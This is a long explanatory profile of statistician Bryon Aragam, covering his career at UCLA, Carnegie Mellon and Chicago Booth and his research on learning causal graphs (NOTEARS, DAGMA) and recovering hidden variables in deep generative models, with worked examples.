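# Bryon Aragam: career and research, from UCLA to Chicago Booth

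## Who is Bryon Aragam, and what has his career been?

Bryon Aragam is a statistician and machine-learning researcher at the University of Chicago Booth School of Business. The university's profile of him for journalists, *Bryon Aragam*, lists his full title as Associate Professor of Econometrics and Statistics and Robert H. Topel Faculty Scholar. Most of his research is about learning causal structure from data, which means working out which quantities influence which others from a table of measurements alone, sometimes when the most important quantities are missing from the table. More recently he has applied these questions to generative AI, the models that produce text and images, to find out what such models learn internally and whether people can interpret it.

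He publishes as Bryon Aragam, but his dissertation is under the name Nikhyl Bryon Aragam and a federal research grant is under Nikhyl Aragam.

### Education and posts

Aragam earned a BA at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, then a master's in applied mathematics and a PhD in statistics at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Aragam's dissertation was *Structure Learning of Linear Bayesian Networks in High-Dimensions* (2015). UCLA's *2016 Conferral of Doctoral Degrees* (2016), the programme for that June's ceremony, lists the statistician Qing Zhou as the dissertation's chair.

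Aragam went from UCLA to the Machine Learning Department at Carnegie Mellon University, where he was a postdoctoral researcher and project scientist. His first paper with Eric Xing, one of his two main collaborators of that period, came out in 2017. By February 2020 he was an assistant professor and Topel Faculty Scholar at Chicago Booth, according to the University of Chicago's seminar announcement *A General Framework for Learning DAGs with NO TEARS* (2020). He had been promoted to associate professor by 16 October 2025, when he gave the talk described in Purdue University's *Bridging Causality and Deep Learning with Causal Generative Models* (2025).

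Aragam gave two talks at Purdue on consecutive days. The first, for engineers and computer scientists, was about generative models that extract causal knowledge from data. The second, for the statistics department, was about learning graphs without assuming a particular formula for how the variables depend on each other, an area in which, by his account, "even basic subroutines are not fully understood." His publications are similarly divided between statistics journals such as the *Annals of Statistics* and machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML.

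His stated interests have changed. In 2020 they included statistical machine learning, nonparametric statistics and optimization. His biography at the university's Becker Friedman Institute, a centre for economics, describes work on latent variable models and on the statistical foundations of tools such as ChatGPT and DALL-E. His Chicago Booth biography now lists causal artificial intelligence first, followed by deep generative models and representation learning. All of these biographies also include open-source software, interpretability, ethics and fairness in AI.

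Booth scheduled Aragam to teach Business Statistics in the winter quarter of 2026. He has also worked as a data science consultant for technology and marketing firms, on survey design, ranking, customer retention and logistics.

### Causal graphs and hidden variables

A wet lawn can explain the ideas that nearly all of Aragam's papers use. Suppose someone records each morning whether it rained overnight, whether the sprinkler ran, and whether the grass is wet. Rain and the sprinkler both wet the grass, so an arrow goes from each of them to wet grass. The resulting drawing is a directed acyclic graph (DAG), which is a set of variables joined by arrows, with no path that leads back to its start. Rain and sprinkler are the "parents" of wet grass.

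A Bayesian network adds probabilities to the drawing. Each variable depends only on its parents, and multiplying the pieces together gives the probability of any combination. If the sprinkler runs on a timer that ignores the weather, then

P(rain, sprinkler, wet) = P(rain) × P(sprinkler) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler),

where the last factor is the chance of wet grass given what the rain and the sprinkler did. Say it rains on 30% of nights, the sprinkler runs on 50%, and rain without the sprinkler leaves the grass wet 90% of the time. A night with rain, no sprinkler and wet grass then has probability 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.135. For three variables the saving over a plain table of probabilities is trivial. For thirty yes-or-no variables the plain table needs more than a billion entries, while a network in which no variable has more than two parents needs at most 120.

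In structure learning, the analyst has the daily records but no drawing, and must estimate the arrows. Three variables allow 25 DAGs and ten allow about 4 × 10¹⁸, so trying them all soon becomes impractical. NOTEARS, a method Aragam developed with colleagues at Carnegie Mellon, replaces this search with a continuous optimization problem.

Even a faster search couldn't determine which way some arrows point. Rain and wet grass are correlated, but an arrow in either direction fits the pair equally well, because P(rain) × P(wet | rain) equals P(wet) × P(rain | wet). Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once you know the third, learning one tells you nothing more about the other. DAGs that imply the same conditional independences form a Markov equivalence class, and tests of independence can't distinguish between members of the same class.

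A third variable sometimes helps show which way the arrows point. Rain and the sprinkler are unrelated in general, but they are linked on mornings when the grass is wet, because if the sprinkler was off, it almost certainly rained. That pattern fits two arrows that meet at wet grass, but not a chain. Without such a pattern, the analyst needs either stronger assumptions or an intervention, which is a change imposed on one variable's mechanism. For example, hosing the lawn wets the grass but doesn't make it rain, which rules out an arrow from wet grass to rain.

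Now suppose nobody recorded the rain. Wet grass, wet pavements and crowded buses still tend to occur together, and a statistician might explain them by a latent variable, a quantity that affects the data but that nobody observed. Whether anyone could recover that variable depends on identifiability, which means that the distribution of the data fixes the model's parameters, exactly or up to a stated ambiguity. For example, a model with hidden rainfall in millimetres predicts exactly the same data as one with hidden rainfall in inches and its coefficients rescaled to match, so even infinitely many mornings of data wouldn't reveal the unit. That ambiguity is harmless, but it would be much worse if the data also fitted a model whose hidden variable was a blend of rain and rush-hour traffic, because then no one could say what the variable meant.

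The problem is harder in modern AI because a deep generative model produces its data by passing latent variables through a neural network, which can transform and mix them in almost any way. Causal representation learning is the attempt to recover these variables and the causal relations among them. In *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025), Aragam and Gemma Moran present the field as a synthesis of existing statistical ideas: latent variable models such as factor analysis, causal graphs with latent variables, and nonparametric statistics combined with deep learning. By then, Aragam had published on all of these with various co-authors.

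### Collaborators

Zhou was the first of these. *Qing Zhou's Homepage* describes genomics as one of Zhou's interests. A typical task in genomics is to infer which genes regulate which others. An analyst may have measurements of thousands of genes from far fewer samples, and most methods for learning DAGs struggle in that setting. The methods in *Structure Learning of Linear Bayesian Networks in High-Dimensions* could estimate graphs with several thousand variables. Aragam and Zhou published an article on the same theme in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2015.

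Arash Amini joined them while Aragam was still at UCLA. In *Concave penalized estimation of sparse Gaussian Bayesian networks*, written for a mathematics meeting, Aragam, Amini and Zhou proposed using tools from regression to estimate these graphs. They continued to work together long after Aragam's doctorate, and his page on dblp, a computer-science bibliography, titled *Bryon Aragam*, lists papers by the three as late as 2022. Several of these papers are about how far a graph can represent the conditional independences in a distribution. In 2017 Aragam, Zhou and Jiaying Gu also described sparsebn, a software package for learning large Bayesian networks.

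At Carnegie Mellon, Aragam worked mainly with Pradeep Ravikumar and Xing. The three wrote the 2018 NOTEARS paper with Xun Zheng. With Chen Dan, they worked on mixture models, which treat a dataset as a blend of several hidden groups, and on when the data determine those groups. This was early work for Aragam on identifiability, which he applied to neural networks some years later.

Ravikumar has been Aragam's most regular collaborator since the move to Chicago. ML Anthology's list of Aragam's machine-learning publications, *Aragam, Bryon*, includes at least one paper with Ravikumar in every year from 2020 to 2024. In the book chapter *Neuro-Causal Models*, Aragam and Ravikumar proposed joining a deep generative model to a causal graph so that the system infers symbolic variables from raw features.

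Aragam's newer co-authors, at Chicago and elsewhere, fall into rough, overlapping groups by subject. Kevin Bello and Chang Deng worked with Aragam and Ravikumar on the optimization methods that grew out of NOTEARS, and Deng and Aragam extended that work to binary data in 2025. Ming Gao's papers with Aragam are about algorithms for learning graphs and how efficient they can be, beginning in 2020 with one that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the graph. Wai Ming Tai co-wrote some of those papers. Tai and Aragam have also studied how much data it takes to learn a mixture and, with Robert Vandermeulen, how known structure among variables makes it easier to estimate their joint distribution.

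Aragam's papers with Goutham Rajendran and Bohdan Kivva are about hidden variables. With Ravikumar, they studied causal graphs among these variables in 2021 and the identifiability of deep generative models in 2022. Aragam, Rajendran, Ravikumar and Simon Buchholz also wrote two papers on learning causal variables and concepts with Bernhard Schölkopf, a prominent researcher in causality and machine learning. The two papers appeared at NeurIPS in 2023 and 2024.

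Aragam's work with Yibo Jiang connects this research to language models. The two wrote about latent causal graphs when the interventions are unknown, then worked with Victor Veitch on embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent words. The three then joined Rajendran and Ravikumar to write the 2024 paper on why language models represent concepts as directions.

### Applied work with Eric Xing's group

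Much of Aragam's work with Xing has little to do with causal graphs. The most distinctive example is personalized regression, developed with Benjamin Lengerich. An ordinary regression fits one set of coefficients to everybody in a dataset. This suits cancer badly, since a mutation that matters in one patient's tumour may be irrelevant in another's. Personalized regression gives each patient a separate model. One patient supplies only one observation, which can't determine dozens of coefficients, so the models have to share information. A 2018 paper in *Bioinformatics* applied personalized regression across many types of cancer. A low-rank version, presented at NeurIPS in 2019, builds each individual's coefficients from a few shared patterns. In a 2021 paper, Lengerich, Aragam, Xing and others combined the idea with structure learning to estimate a Bayesian network whose arrows differ from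 sample to sample.

Haohan Wang was the lead author on the genetics papers. A genome-wide association study scans very many genetric variants for those associated with a disease or trait. A well-known problem is that if the patients and the healthy controls come from different populations, variants that merely mark ancestry will look like risk factors. Linear mixed models correct for this by including a term for how closely the subjects are related. Wang, Aragam and Xing published a version for mixed datasets in 2017 and a study of the trade-offs of such models in 2022. With Lengerich, they also worked on the Precision Lasso (2019), a method for choosing relevant variables in genomic data when many of the candidates are correlated, which makes it hard to select among them with a standard method.

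Unlike the other papers, Aragam's 2019 ICML paper with Aurick Qiao, Bingjing Zhang and Xing is about computer systems, specifically fault tolerance. Training a large model can occupy many computers for so long that one of them is likely to fail. The usual remedy is to save copies of the model and go back to the last one. But much of machine learning uses "iterative-convergent" algorithms, meaning they repeat small corrections until the parameters settle. Later steps can often repair some of the damage from a failure, so the important measure is how many extra steps the failure adds.

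### Honors and funding

Aragam's university biographies list two honors, a graduate research fellowship from the US National Science Foundation while he was at UCLA and the title of Topel Faculty Scholar at Booth.

The NSF and the National Institutes of Health support Aragam's research, according to the University of Chicago. OpenGrants, a grants database, lists a $200,000 NSF award for *Nonparametric causal factor models for reliable generative AI*, with Aragam as principal investigator. The entry is dated 31 May 2029, presumably when the funding ends. The project is about how and when generative models learn reusable causal structure. This includes how they escape the curse of dimensionality, the rapid growth in the data an estimator needs as the number of variables rises. Aragam also plans to build models whose internal factors people can interpret and test.

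## How did he make learning causal graphs a problem of continuous optimization?

Twenty variables allow about 2 × 10⁷² DAGs, and the number grows faster than exponentially as variables are added. Finding the best-scoring DAG is NP-hard, so nobody expects an algorithm that is fast on every dataset. Several DAGs can also fit the same data perfectly, as with rain and wet grass.

Aragam and Zhou give a small example in their 2015 article. In the chain X₁ → X₂ → X₃, each arrow has weight 1 and each variable has its own normal noise with variance 1, so X₂ is X₁ plus noise and X₃ is X₂ plus noise. The same joint distribution results from generating X₃ before X₂, with X₃ equal to X₁ plus noise of variance 2 and X₂ equal to ½X₁ + ½X₃ plus noise of variance ½. This second graph has three arrows instead of two. The graphs aren't even Markov equivalent, since the chain makes X₁ and X₃ independent given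 X₂ and the three-arrow graph implies no independences. With p variables, as many as p! different graphs can produce the same distribution, one for each ordering of the variables. Aragam and Zhou aimed to find one with the fewest arrows.

Many earlier methods narrowed the choice of graphs by assuming faithfulness, which means that the data contain no conditional independences except those the graph implies. The assumption can fail when effects cancel. For example, if a drug raises blood pressure directly and lowers it by the same amount through a second route, the drug and blood pressure look unrelated. Aragam and Zhou's theory doesn't require faithfulness.

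### A penalty that nearly counts arrows

Their method minimizes a score with two parts. The negative log-likelihood measures how badly a graph and its weights fit the data, and a penalty discourages arrows. Penalizing the number of arrows directly is awkward to optimize because the count jumps as soon as a weight leaves zero. The usual substitute is the L1 penalty, the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is continuous but depends on the size of the weights. In the example above, it is 2 for both the chain (1 + 1) and the three-arrow graph (½ + 1 + ½), even though the chain has fewer arrows.

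A concave penalty rises steeply near zero and then levels off. Aragam and Zhou used the minimax concave penalty, which for a weight of size t is

p(t) = λt − t²/(2γ) up to t = λγ, and λ²γ/2 from there on.

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty and γ sets how gradually it flattens. Every weight beyond the cutoff adds the same amount to the penalty. With a cutoff below ½, the penalty is three units for the three-arrow graph and two for the chain. Aragam and Zhou proved that, as the sample grows, a penalty of this kind gives the sparsest DAG the best score among the solutions they consider. No convex penalty, including L1, meets the conditions of that theorem. The proof assumes a fixed number of variables, but the method was intended for data with far more variables than samples. In his dissertation, Aragam derived error bounds in that setting for a related estimator based on penalized least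 squares.

The likelihood is also nonconvex, meaning that it can have valleys that aren't the lowest point. A variable with weights β and noise standard deviation ω contributes n log ω + ‖x − Xβ‖²/(2ω²), where x holds the variable's n observations and X the whole dataset. Aragam and Zhou borrowed a change of variables from regression, ρ = 1/ω and φ = β/ω, which turns this into −n log ρ + ½‖ρx − Xφ‖². φ is zero exactly where β is zero, so the graph stays the same. The new expression is convex, but the ban on cycles remains nonconvex.

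They handled cycles by coordinate descent, which adjusts a few parameters at a time while holding the rest fixed. The algorithm visits each pair of variables in turn and checks whether an arrow in either direction would close a cycle. If one would, it sets that arrow's weight to zero and optimizes the opposite one. If neither would, it keeps whichever arrow gives the better score. Each update has an exact formula, so it takes very little computation. The algorithm starts with a penalty strong enough to leave the graph empty, then weakens the penalty in stages, starting each stage from the previous answer. For 8,000 variables, a run of 20 estimates took about an hour.

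In simulations with 200 variables, about 185 true arrows and at least as many samples as variables, Aragam and Zhou's method averaged 129 errors, counted as the number of arrows one would have to add, delete or reverse to get the true graph (the structural Hamming distance). A standard greedy search averaged 400, but the PC algorithm, an older method that tests for conditional independence, averaged only 97. Their method did better than PC when variables outnumbered samples, which was the case they cared about. They also picked each method's best graph by comparing its estimates with the true graph, which is unknown for real data.

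*Learning Large-Scale Bayesian Networks with the sparsebn Package* (Aragam, Gu and Zhou, 2017) describes the software that followed, a package for the statistical language R. It is aimed at problems such as gene expression, where there may be 20,000 genes and 100 samples. The package also accepts experimental data. If an experimenter has fixed a gene's activity in some samples, those samples carry no information about what normally determines its activity, so the package leaves them out of that gene's part of the likelihood but still uses them for every other gene.

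### An equation that means "no cycles"

Coordinate descent still has to check for cycles one arrow at a time. In *DAGs with NO TEARS*, Zheng, Aragam and colleagues (2018) replaced these checks with a single smooth equation, so that a general-purpose optimizer could adjust all the weights at once. The method is called NOTEARS.

It stores the graph as a d × d matrix W, where d is the number of variables and wᵢⱼ is the weight of the arrow from variable i to variable j. A zero means no arrow. If X is the data table, with n rows, then XW contains the prediction of every variable from its parents. The score is

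F(W) = (1/2n)‖X − XW‖² + λ‖W‖₁,

which is the squared prediction error plus an L1 penalty. Without a further condition, the optimizer could simply let two variables predict each other.

The acyclicity condition comes from the powers of a matrix B, which has a 1 in row i and column j if an arrow runs from i to j, and a 0 otherwise. The same entry of B² is the sum of bᵢₘ × bₘⱼ over every m. Each product is 1 only if arrows run from i to m and from m to j, so the sum is the number of two-step routes from i to j. In the same way, the entries of Bᵏ are the numbers of k-step routes. The diagonal entries are for routes that end where they began, and the trace, written tr, is the sum of those entries. A graph is therefore acyclic exactly when tr(Bᵏ) = 0 for every k ≥ 1.

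Adding these traces directly is impractical, because the counts soon become too large for a computer to handle accurately. The matrix exponential, e^B = I + B + B²/2! + B³/3! + …, tames them by dividing the k-th power by k!. The identity matrix I contributes d to the trace, so tr(e^B) − d is zero only for a DAG. With real-valued weights there is one more problem, since a cycle with a negative product could cancel one with a positive product. Zheng and colleagues therefore squared every entry first, which they write as W∘W. The constraint is

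h(W) = tr(e^(W∘W)) − d = 0.

Two variables are enough to see it work. Let the arrow from the first to the second have weight a and the arrow back have weight b. Then W∘W has a² and b² off the diagonal and zeros on it. Its odd powers also have zeros on the diagonal, because a route can only return home in an even number of steps. Its even powers have (ab)², (ab)⁴ and so on in both diagonal places. Adding up the series gives

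h = 2(1 + (ab)²/2! + (ab)⁴/4! + …) − 2 = 2cosh(ab) − 2.

This is zero only if a or b is zero, meaning at least one arrow is absent. When a = b = 1 it is about 1.09, and when b falls to 0.1 it is about 0.01. So h also measures how far a graph is from being acyclic, and an optimizer can reduce it gradually.

The slope has a simple formula too, ∇h(W) = (e^(W∘W))ᵀ ∘ 2W, where ᵀ swaps rows and columns. The entry for the arrow from i to j is 2wᵢⱼ times a weighted count of the routes from j back to i, so it is zero if there are no such routes. Following the slope of h therefore shrinks only arrows that lie on a cycle. In the two-variable case, the slope with respect to a is 2b sinh(ab), which is zero when b is zero.

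To combine the score and the constraint, Zheng and colleagues used a standard technique called the augmented Lagrangian. The optimizer minimizes

F(W) + (ρ/2)h(W)² + αh(W)

with no constraint at all, then raises α by ρh(W) and starts again from the new W. As long as cycles remain, they become more expensive each time. Fewer than ten rounds usually brought h down to a tiny tolerance such as 10⁻⁸. Since that isn't quite zero, a last step deletes every arrow whose weight is below 0.3 in absolute value, which breaks any faint remaining cycles and removes some false arrows as well. The whole method takes about 50 lines of Python.

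The continuous formulation doesn't make the problem easy in the worst case. The set of matrices with h(W) = 0 is nonconvex, so the optimizer may stop at a point that is only locally best.

### How well NOTEARS did

Zheng and colleagues tested NOTEARS on random graphs of 10 to 100 variables, with either 20 or 1,000 samples. They drew positive and negative weights at random, between 0.5 and 2 in size, and used three kinds of noise. They mainly compared NOTEARS with a fast version of greedy search. The two methods did about equally well on sparse graphs, but NOTEARS made clearly fewer errors on denser ones, and the gap grew with the number of variables. This was despite scoring that favoured greedy search by counting any arrow it left undirected as correct.

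They also checked how often the optimizer got stuck in local minima by comparing it with an exact solver on ten-variable graphs. In one setting with 20 samples and no L1 penalty, the best possible score was 3.85 (lower is better) and NOTEARS reached 3.88. Deleting the small weights then raised the score to 5.36. With 1,000 samples, the score after deletion was 5.02, and the best possible was 4.97. In these small cases, local minima did little harm, but the crude threshold for deleting weights did much more when there were few samples.

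The results on the one real dataset were less encouraging. It has measurements of 11 proteins and phospholipids in 7,466 human immune cells, along with a network of 20 arrows that biologists broadly accept. NOTEARS drew 16 arrows and greedy search drew 17, and each made 22 errors, two more than a graph with no arrows would have.

In 2020 Aragam co-wrote two extensions of the method. One is a nonparametric version, which replaces each weight with a measure of how strongly one variable responds to another. The other, DYNOTEARS, is a version for time series.

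### DAGMA and long cycles

Dividing by k! keeps the numbers manageable, but it also hides long cycles. Consider a loop of 13 variables in which every weight is 0.9. Its contribution to the NOTEARS constraint is about 10⁻¹⁰, which is below the usual tolerance, so the optimizer would accept the loop as acyclic. Bello, Aragam and Ravikumar (2022), in *DAGMA*, proposed a different constraint,

h(W) = −log det(sI − W∘W) + d log s,

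where det is the determinant and s is a positive number, often 1. The formula applies only while s is larger than every eigenvalue of W∘W in absolute value. All DAGs meet that condition, because their eigenvalues are zero. With s = 1, expanding the logarithm gives the same traces as before, but divided by k and not k!. For the 13-variable loop the value is about 0.067, which no optimizer would mistake for zero. For two variables it is −log(1 − a²b²), again zero only if an arrow is missing.

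The slope is also larger, which gives the optimizer a stronger signal. Computing either constraint takes a number of steps that grows with the cube of d, but computers have very efficient routines for determinants, so the new one was about ten times faster in practice. Bello and colleagues also dropped the augmented Lagrangian. Instead, DAGMA minimizes μF(W) + h(W) for a decreasing series of values of μ, so acyclicity gradually gains weight relative to fit, and in the limit the answer must be a DAG.

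Their main tests used 1,000 samples from linear models on fairly dense graphs, with about four arrows per variable. GOLEM, a competing method from another group, uses a Gaussian likelihood as its score. Each cell gives the average number of errors and the running time.

| Variables | True arrows (about) | DAGMA | GOLEM | NOTEARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 7 in 7 s | 4 in 155 s | 11 in 32 s |
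| 100 | 400 | 18 in 59 s | 71 in 459 s | 76 in 1,129 s |
| 800 | 3,200 | 286 in 1.2 h | 2,919 in 7.1 h | 829 in 28.8 h |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 474 in 2.1 h | 4,083 in 12.5 h | no result in 36 h |

When neural networks generated the data, DAGMA was roughly as accurate as the nonlinear version of NOTEARS and three to ten times faster.

### The variance problem

By then, Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) had already published a serious criticism of such experiments. In *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, they argued that the variances in the simulated data revealed which way the arrows pointed. In a typical simulation, each variable inherits variation from its parents and adds its own noise, so variances tend to rise along the arrows. A least-squares score favors arrows that point from low variance to high.

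Suppose A has variance 1 and B equals A plus independent noise of variance 1, so that B has variance 2. If the arrow runs from A to B, the total squared error is 2, made up of 1 for A, which has no parent, and 1 for the noise in B. If the arrow runs from B to A, the total is 2.5, made up of 2 for B and ½ for the variance in A that B doesn't predict. Least squares therefore picks the right arrow. But if A is recorded in units ten times smaller, its variance becomes 100. The right arrow then scores 100 + 1 = 101 and the wrong one 2 + 50 = 52, so least squares picks the wrong arrow even though only the units have changed. If both variables are rescaled to variance 1, the scores tie, as they should for two correlated normal variables.

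Reisach and colleagues defined "varsortability" as the share of directed paths that end at a variable with a higher variance than the one they started from. It averaged above 0.94 in their simulations, which followed the designs used for NOTEARS and GOLEM. They wrote a deliberately naive method that sorts the variables by variance and regresses each one on those before it. On the raw data, this method matched NOTEARS and GOLEM. When they standardized the data, giving every variable the same variance, NOTEARS did far worse. On the protein data, varsortability was 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

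The scale of the data is legitimate evidence if every variable has the same noise variance, as in the experiments by Zheng and colleagues, and statisticians have proved that it then identifies the DAG. But an analyst with real data has no way of knowing which units, such as grams or kilograms, would make the noise variances equal. The criticism does not affect the acyclicity constraint, since h(W) = 0 means the same thing whatever score is used. It does undermine the evidence that the whole method finds causes, including the error counts in the table above, because DAGMA's linear tests used the same range of weights, equal noise variances and least squares.

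Standardizing the data doesn't make a benchmark safe, either. Reisach and colleagues found that correlations between neighbours in a simulated chain tend to strengthen along the arrows, so one can still guess the chain's direction correctly more often than not.

### A score that ignores the units

Aragam's group accepted much of this. In *Markov Equivalence and Consistency in Differentiable Structure Learning*, Deng, Bello and colleagues (2024) wrote that least squares had become the default "despite its known statistical limitations." They found that NOTEARS, GOLEM and DAGMA did no better than an empty graph on standardized data. To fix this, they kept the continuous constraint but replaced the least-squares score with a likelihood and a concave penalty, a slightly modified version of the penalty Aragam and Zhou had used in 2015.

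The two-variable example shows why this helps. When the noise variances are free parameters, the Gaussian likelihood depends on their product. For A → B the product is 1 × 1 = 1, and for the reverse it is 2 × ½ = 1. After the change of units the products are 100 × 1 and 2 × 50, still equal. Both directions have the same likelihood whatever the units, so a change of units can't reverse the arrow. However, the method no longer determines the arrow's direction.

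For larger graphs, Deng and colleagues proved that with a small enough penalty and a growing sample, the best-scoring solutions are exactly the sparsest DAGs that fit the distribution. If faithfulness also holds, those DAGs make up the Markov equivalence class of the true graph. For Gaussian data, they also proved that standardizing doesn't change which graphs score best. The first two results extend to nonlinear models under some technical conditions, mainly that only finitely many parameter settings produce the same distribution.

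These theorems all concern the global minimum, but the optimizer is still guaranteed to find only a local one. With 10 variables, the new method did equally well on raw and standardized data, as the theory predicts. With 50, it did somewhat worse on standardized data, which Deng and colleagues attributed to the harder optimization. The theory therefore answers the objection about units well, but in practice the method becomes more sensitive to units as graphs grow. The 2024 paper also tested the score on binary variables, before the 2025 work on such data.

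None of this work deals with hidden common causes. To read the learned arrows as causal, an analyst has to assume that no unrecorded variable influences two of the recorded ones. Bello and colleagues concede that real settings where this is true are very hard to find.

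## When can hidden variables be recovered, and why does he tie interpretability to that?

NOTEARS and DAGMA draw arrows between recorded variables. In much of Aragam's later work, the interesting variables are hidden, like the biological processes behind thousands of gene measurements. The analyst then has to find the variables as well as the arrows between them.

*Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* introduces the problem with factor analysis, the classical tool for finding hidden variables. The model is x = Bz + ε, where x holds the measurements, z the hidden factors and ε random error. The matrix B contains the loadings, which are how strongly each factor affects each measurement.

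Let z₁ be overnight rain and z₂ the morning's traffic. Suppose they are independent and normally distributed, each measured from its average and scaled to variance 1. Apart from measurement error,

puddles = z₁, fumes = z₂, bus delays = z₁ + z₂.

Now rotate the factors by 45 degrees, which gives u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2. In terms of these,

puddles = 0.71u₁ − 0.71u₂, fumes = 0.71u₁ + 0.71u₂, bus delays = 1.41u₁.

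In this version, u₁ is a general "bad morning" factor that explains bus delays by itself, and u₂ is a contrast between traffic and rain. The new factors are also independent and normal with variance 1, because a cloud of such points is round and rotating it doesn't change its shape. Both versions, and every other rotation, therefore predict exactly the same data, so no amount of data can show that rain and traffic are the real factors.

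If the factors are independent but not normal, the cloud isn't round. For example, two uniform variables fill a square, and turning it by 45 degrees visibly changes it into a diamond. In a linear model without measurement error, this lack of roundness is enough to determine the factors up to their order and scale.

A deep generative model replaces Bz with f(z), where f can be almost any function. This makes the hidden variables much harder to recover, because f can undo any reversible distortion of them, and independence no longer rules out such distortions. Aragam and his co-authors have looked for extra assumptions or data that rule them out.

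### Clusters in the hidden variables

One approach grew out of Aragam's work on mixtures at Carnegie Mellon. Without some restriction, there are endless ways to split a dataset into hidden groups. In *Identifiability of Nonparametric Mixture Models and Bayes Optimal Clustering* (2018), Aragam, Dan, Xing and Ravikumar proposed a condition called clusterability. Under this condition, the data determine the groups without a formula for each group's shape. To estimate the groups, one can fit a mixture of simple components, such as normal distributions, and then cluster the components.

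Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues (2021), in *Learning latent causal graphs via mixture oracles*, applied this idea to hidden variables with a limited number of values. Suppose each morning is either rainy or dry and traffic is either heavy or light. Measurements of puddles then form two clusters, as do measurements of fumes. Bus delays form four, provided each combination of rain and traffic gives them a different distribution. Puddles and fumes together form 2 × 2 = 4 clusters, so they have no hidden cause in common. Puddles and delays together form four clusters instead of 2 × 4 = 8, so they must share a cause with two values. Counts like these show which hidden variables affect which measurements, and the cluster sizes then give the hidden variables' joint probabilities.

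The method assumes that no measurement affects another and that every combination of hidden values occurs and has a distinct effect on the measurements. It also assumes that the measurements affected by one hidden variable are never a subset of those affected by another. The data then determine how many hidden variables there are and how many values each has, but not their labels. If faithfulness also holds, the data determine the arrows between the hidden variables up to Markov equivalence.

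In 600 simulations on graphs with 3 to 25 arrows, Kivva and colleagues used a standard clustering algorithm to count the clusters. The average number of errors was at most 1.33 for any problem size. The team expects clustering to be the main obstacle to solving larger problems.

In *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (2022), Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues allowed continuous hidden variables that are normally distributed within each cluster. They required f to be piecewise affine, meaning that it consists of flat pieces joined at creases, as in many neural networks. Earlier theorems about such models needed an additional recorded variable for each observation. They proved that clusters can replace this variable, even if the number of clusters is unknown.

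As long as f doesn't fold too much of the hidden space onto itself, the data determine the hidden distribution up to an affine map, which can rotate, stretch and shift it. That still allows the 45-degree blend. To exclude it, Kivva and colleagues assume that the hidden variables are independent within each cluster, and that between some two clusters the variance of each variable changes by a different factor. For example, if rain and traffic both have variance 1 in summer, but rain has variance 4 in winter while traffic stays at 1, the blends u₁ and u₂ are uncorrelated in summer but have covariance (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5 in winter, so they aren't independent within each cluster. Under these assumptions, the data determine the hidden variables except for their order, scale and zero point.

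Without the restriction on folding, recovery can fail. For example, if f takes absolute values, equal clusters centred at −2, −1 and 3 produce the same data as equal clusters centred at −2, 1 and 3, although no shift or rescaling turns one set into the other.

Kivva and colleagues also trained a clustered model ten times on images of handwritten digits. The variables it learned in different runs had a correlation of about 0.7 on a strict measure and above 0.9 on a looser one. This is evidence of stability, but the runs could agree and still be wrong. The theorems are also about the exact likelihood, which is too hard to optimize in realistic networks, so people train these models with an approximation.

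### Experiments on hidden variables

Clusters can reveal the hidden variables without showing which way the arrows between them point. Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing*, used interventions to find those directions. The analyst has one ordinary dataset and several others, each with one hidden variable changed, as when a drug alters one process in a cell. The analyst does not know which variable changed and has no before-and-after pairs of the same cell.

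The proof compares the probability density of an observation in two datasets. Suppose z₁ has no parents and an intervention raises its variance from 1 to 4. Then

log p(x | intervention) − log p(x | ordinary) = 0.375z₁² − 0.69.

The function f drops out because it distorts both datasets in the same way. The densities of the raw data, such as pixels, are therefore enough to work out the size of z₁ in each image. For a variable with parents, the expression is more complicated but still quadratic. The proof starts with the variables that have no parents and proceeds down the graph.

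Buchholz and colleagues assume that the hidden variables are normal and depend on each other linearly. The function f can be any differentiable function that maps different hidden states to different observations. They also require at least one intervention on every hidden variable. If each intervention is perfect, meaning it cuts the variable off from its parents, the data determine the variables, f and the whole hidden graph, up to order and scale. If the interventions only change how strongly the parents act, the data determine which variables are upstream of which, but not the individual arrows. If they change only the random noise in variables that have parents, every graph fits the data.

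To estimate such a model, Buchholz and colleagues trained a neural network to distinguish ordinary data from data with an intervention. Its last layer has the quadratic form that the theory predicts, and the NOTEARS constraint penalizes cycles in the hidden graph. They tested it on simulated images of balls, with the balls' coordinates as the hidden variables. For five balls, the estimated coordinates had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true ones, compared with 0.31 for a variational autoencoder (VAE), a standard deep generative model. For ten balls, the correlation was 0.89, but the graphs had 11 errors on average, out of about 37 arrows. The method works much better if the interventions shift a variable's average. Without a shift, the theorem still applies, but training often fails to find the solution.

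In *Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions* (2023), Jiang and Aragam dropped the assumptions of normality and linearity and tried to recover only the graph. They relied on which measurements are independent in each dataset. Suppose rain makes traffic heavier, so puddles and fumes tend to occur together. If the city fixes the amount of traffic regardless of the weather, puddles and fumes become independent. But an analyst who doesn't know what the city changed could explain this just as well by an arrow from traffic to rain and an intervention on the rain.

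Jiang and Aragam define an isolated edge as an arrow from a variable with no parents to a variable with no other parents. They proved that isolated edges are the only arrows whose direction remains unknown after one perfect intervention on each hidden variable. The theorem requires dependences between hidden variables to show up in the measurements. It also excludes "imaginary subsets", roughly groups of measurements that remain linked in every dataset even though no single hidden variable affects them all. Jiang and Aragam tested the method on small simulated graphs but left the theory of estimation from finite samples to future work.

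### Asking for fewer variables

A model of images might have a thousand hidden variables, and few people could run an experiment for each. In *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) tried to recover only the concepts that someone cares about. They borrowed the assumption from research on language models that a concept is a direction in the hidden space. If a is the direction for redness, the redness of an image is a·z, a weighted sum of its hidden variables z.

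This approach needs filtered data but no interventions. The analyst might have a general collection of images, another of mostly dark red objects and another of mostly small ones. Rajendran and colleagues proved that n + 2 such datasets are typically enough to recover n concepts. Seven datasets would therefore be enough for five concepts, however many hidden variables there are. By contrast, the researchers estimate that recovering all of a thousand hidden variables would take about a thousand datasets.

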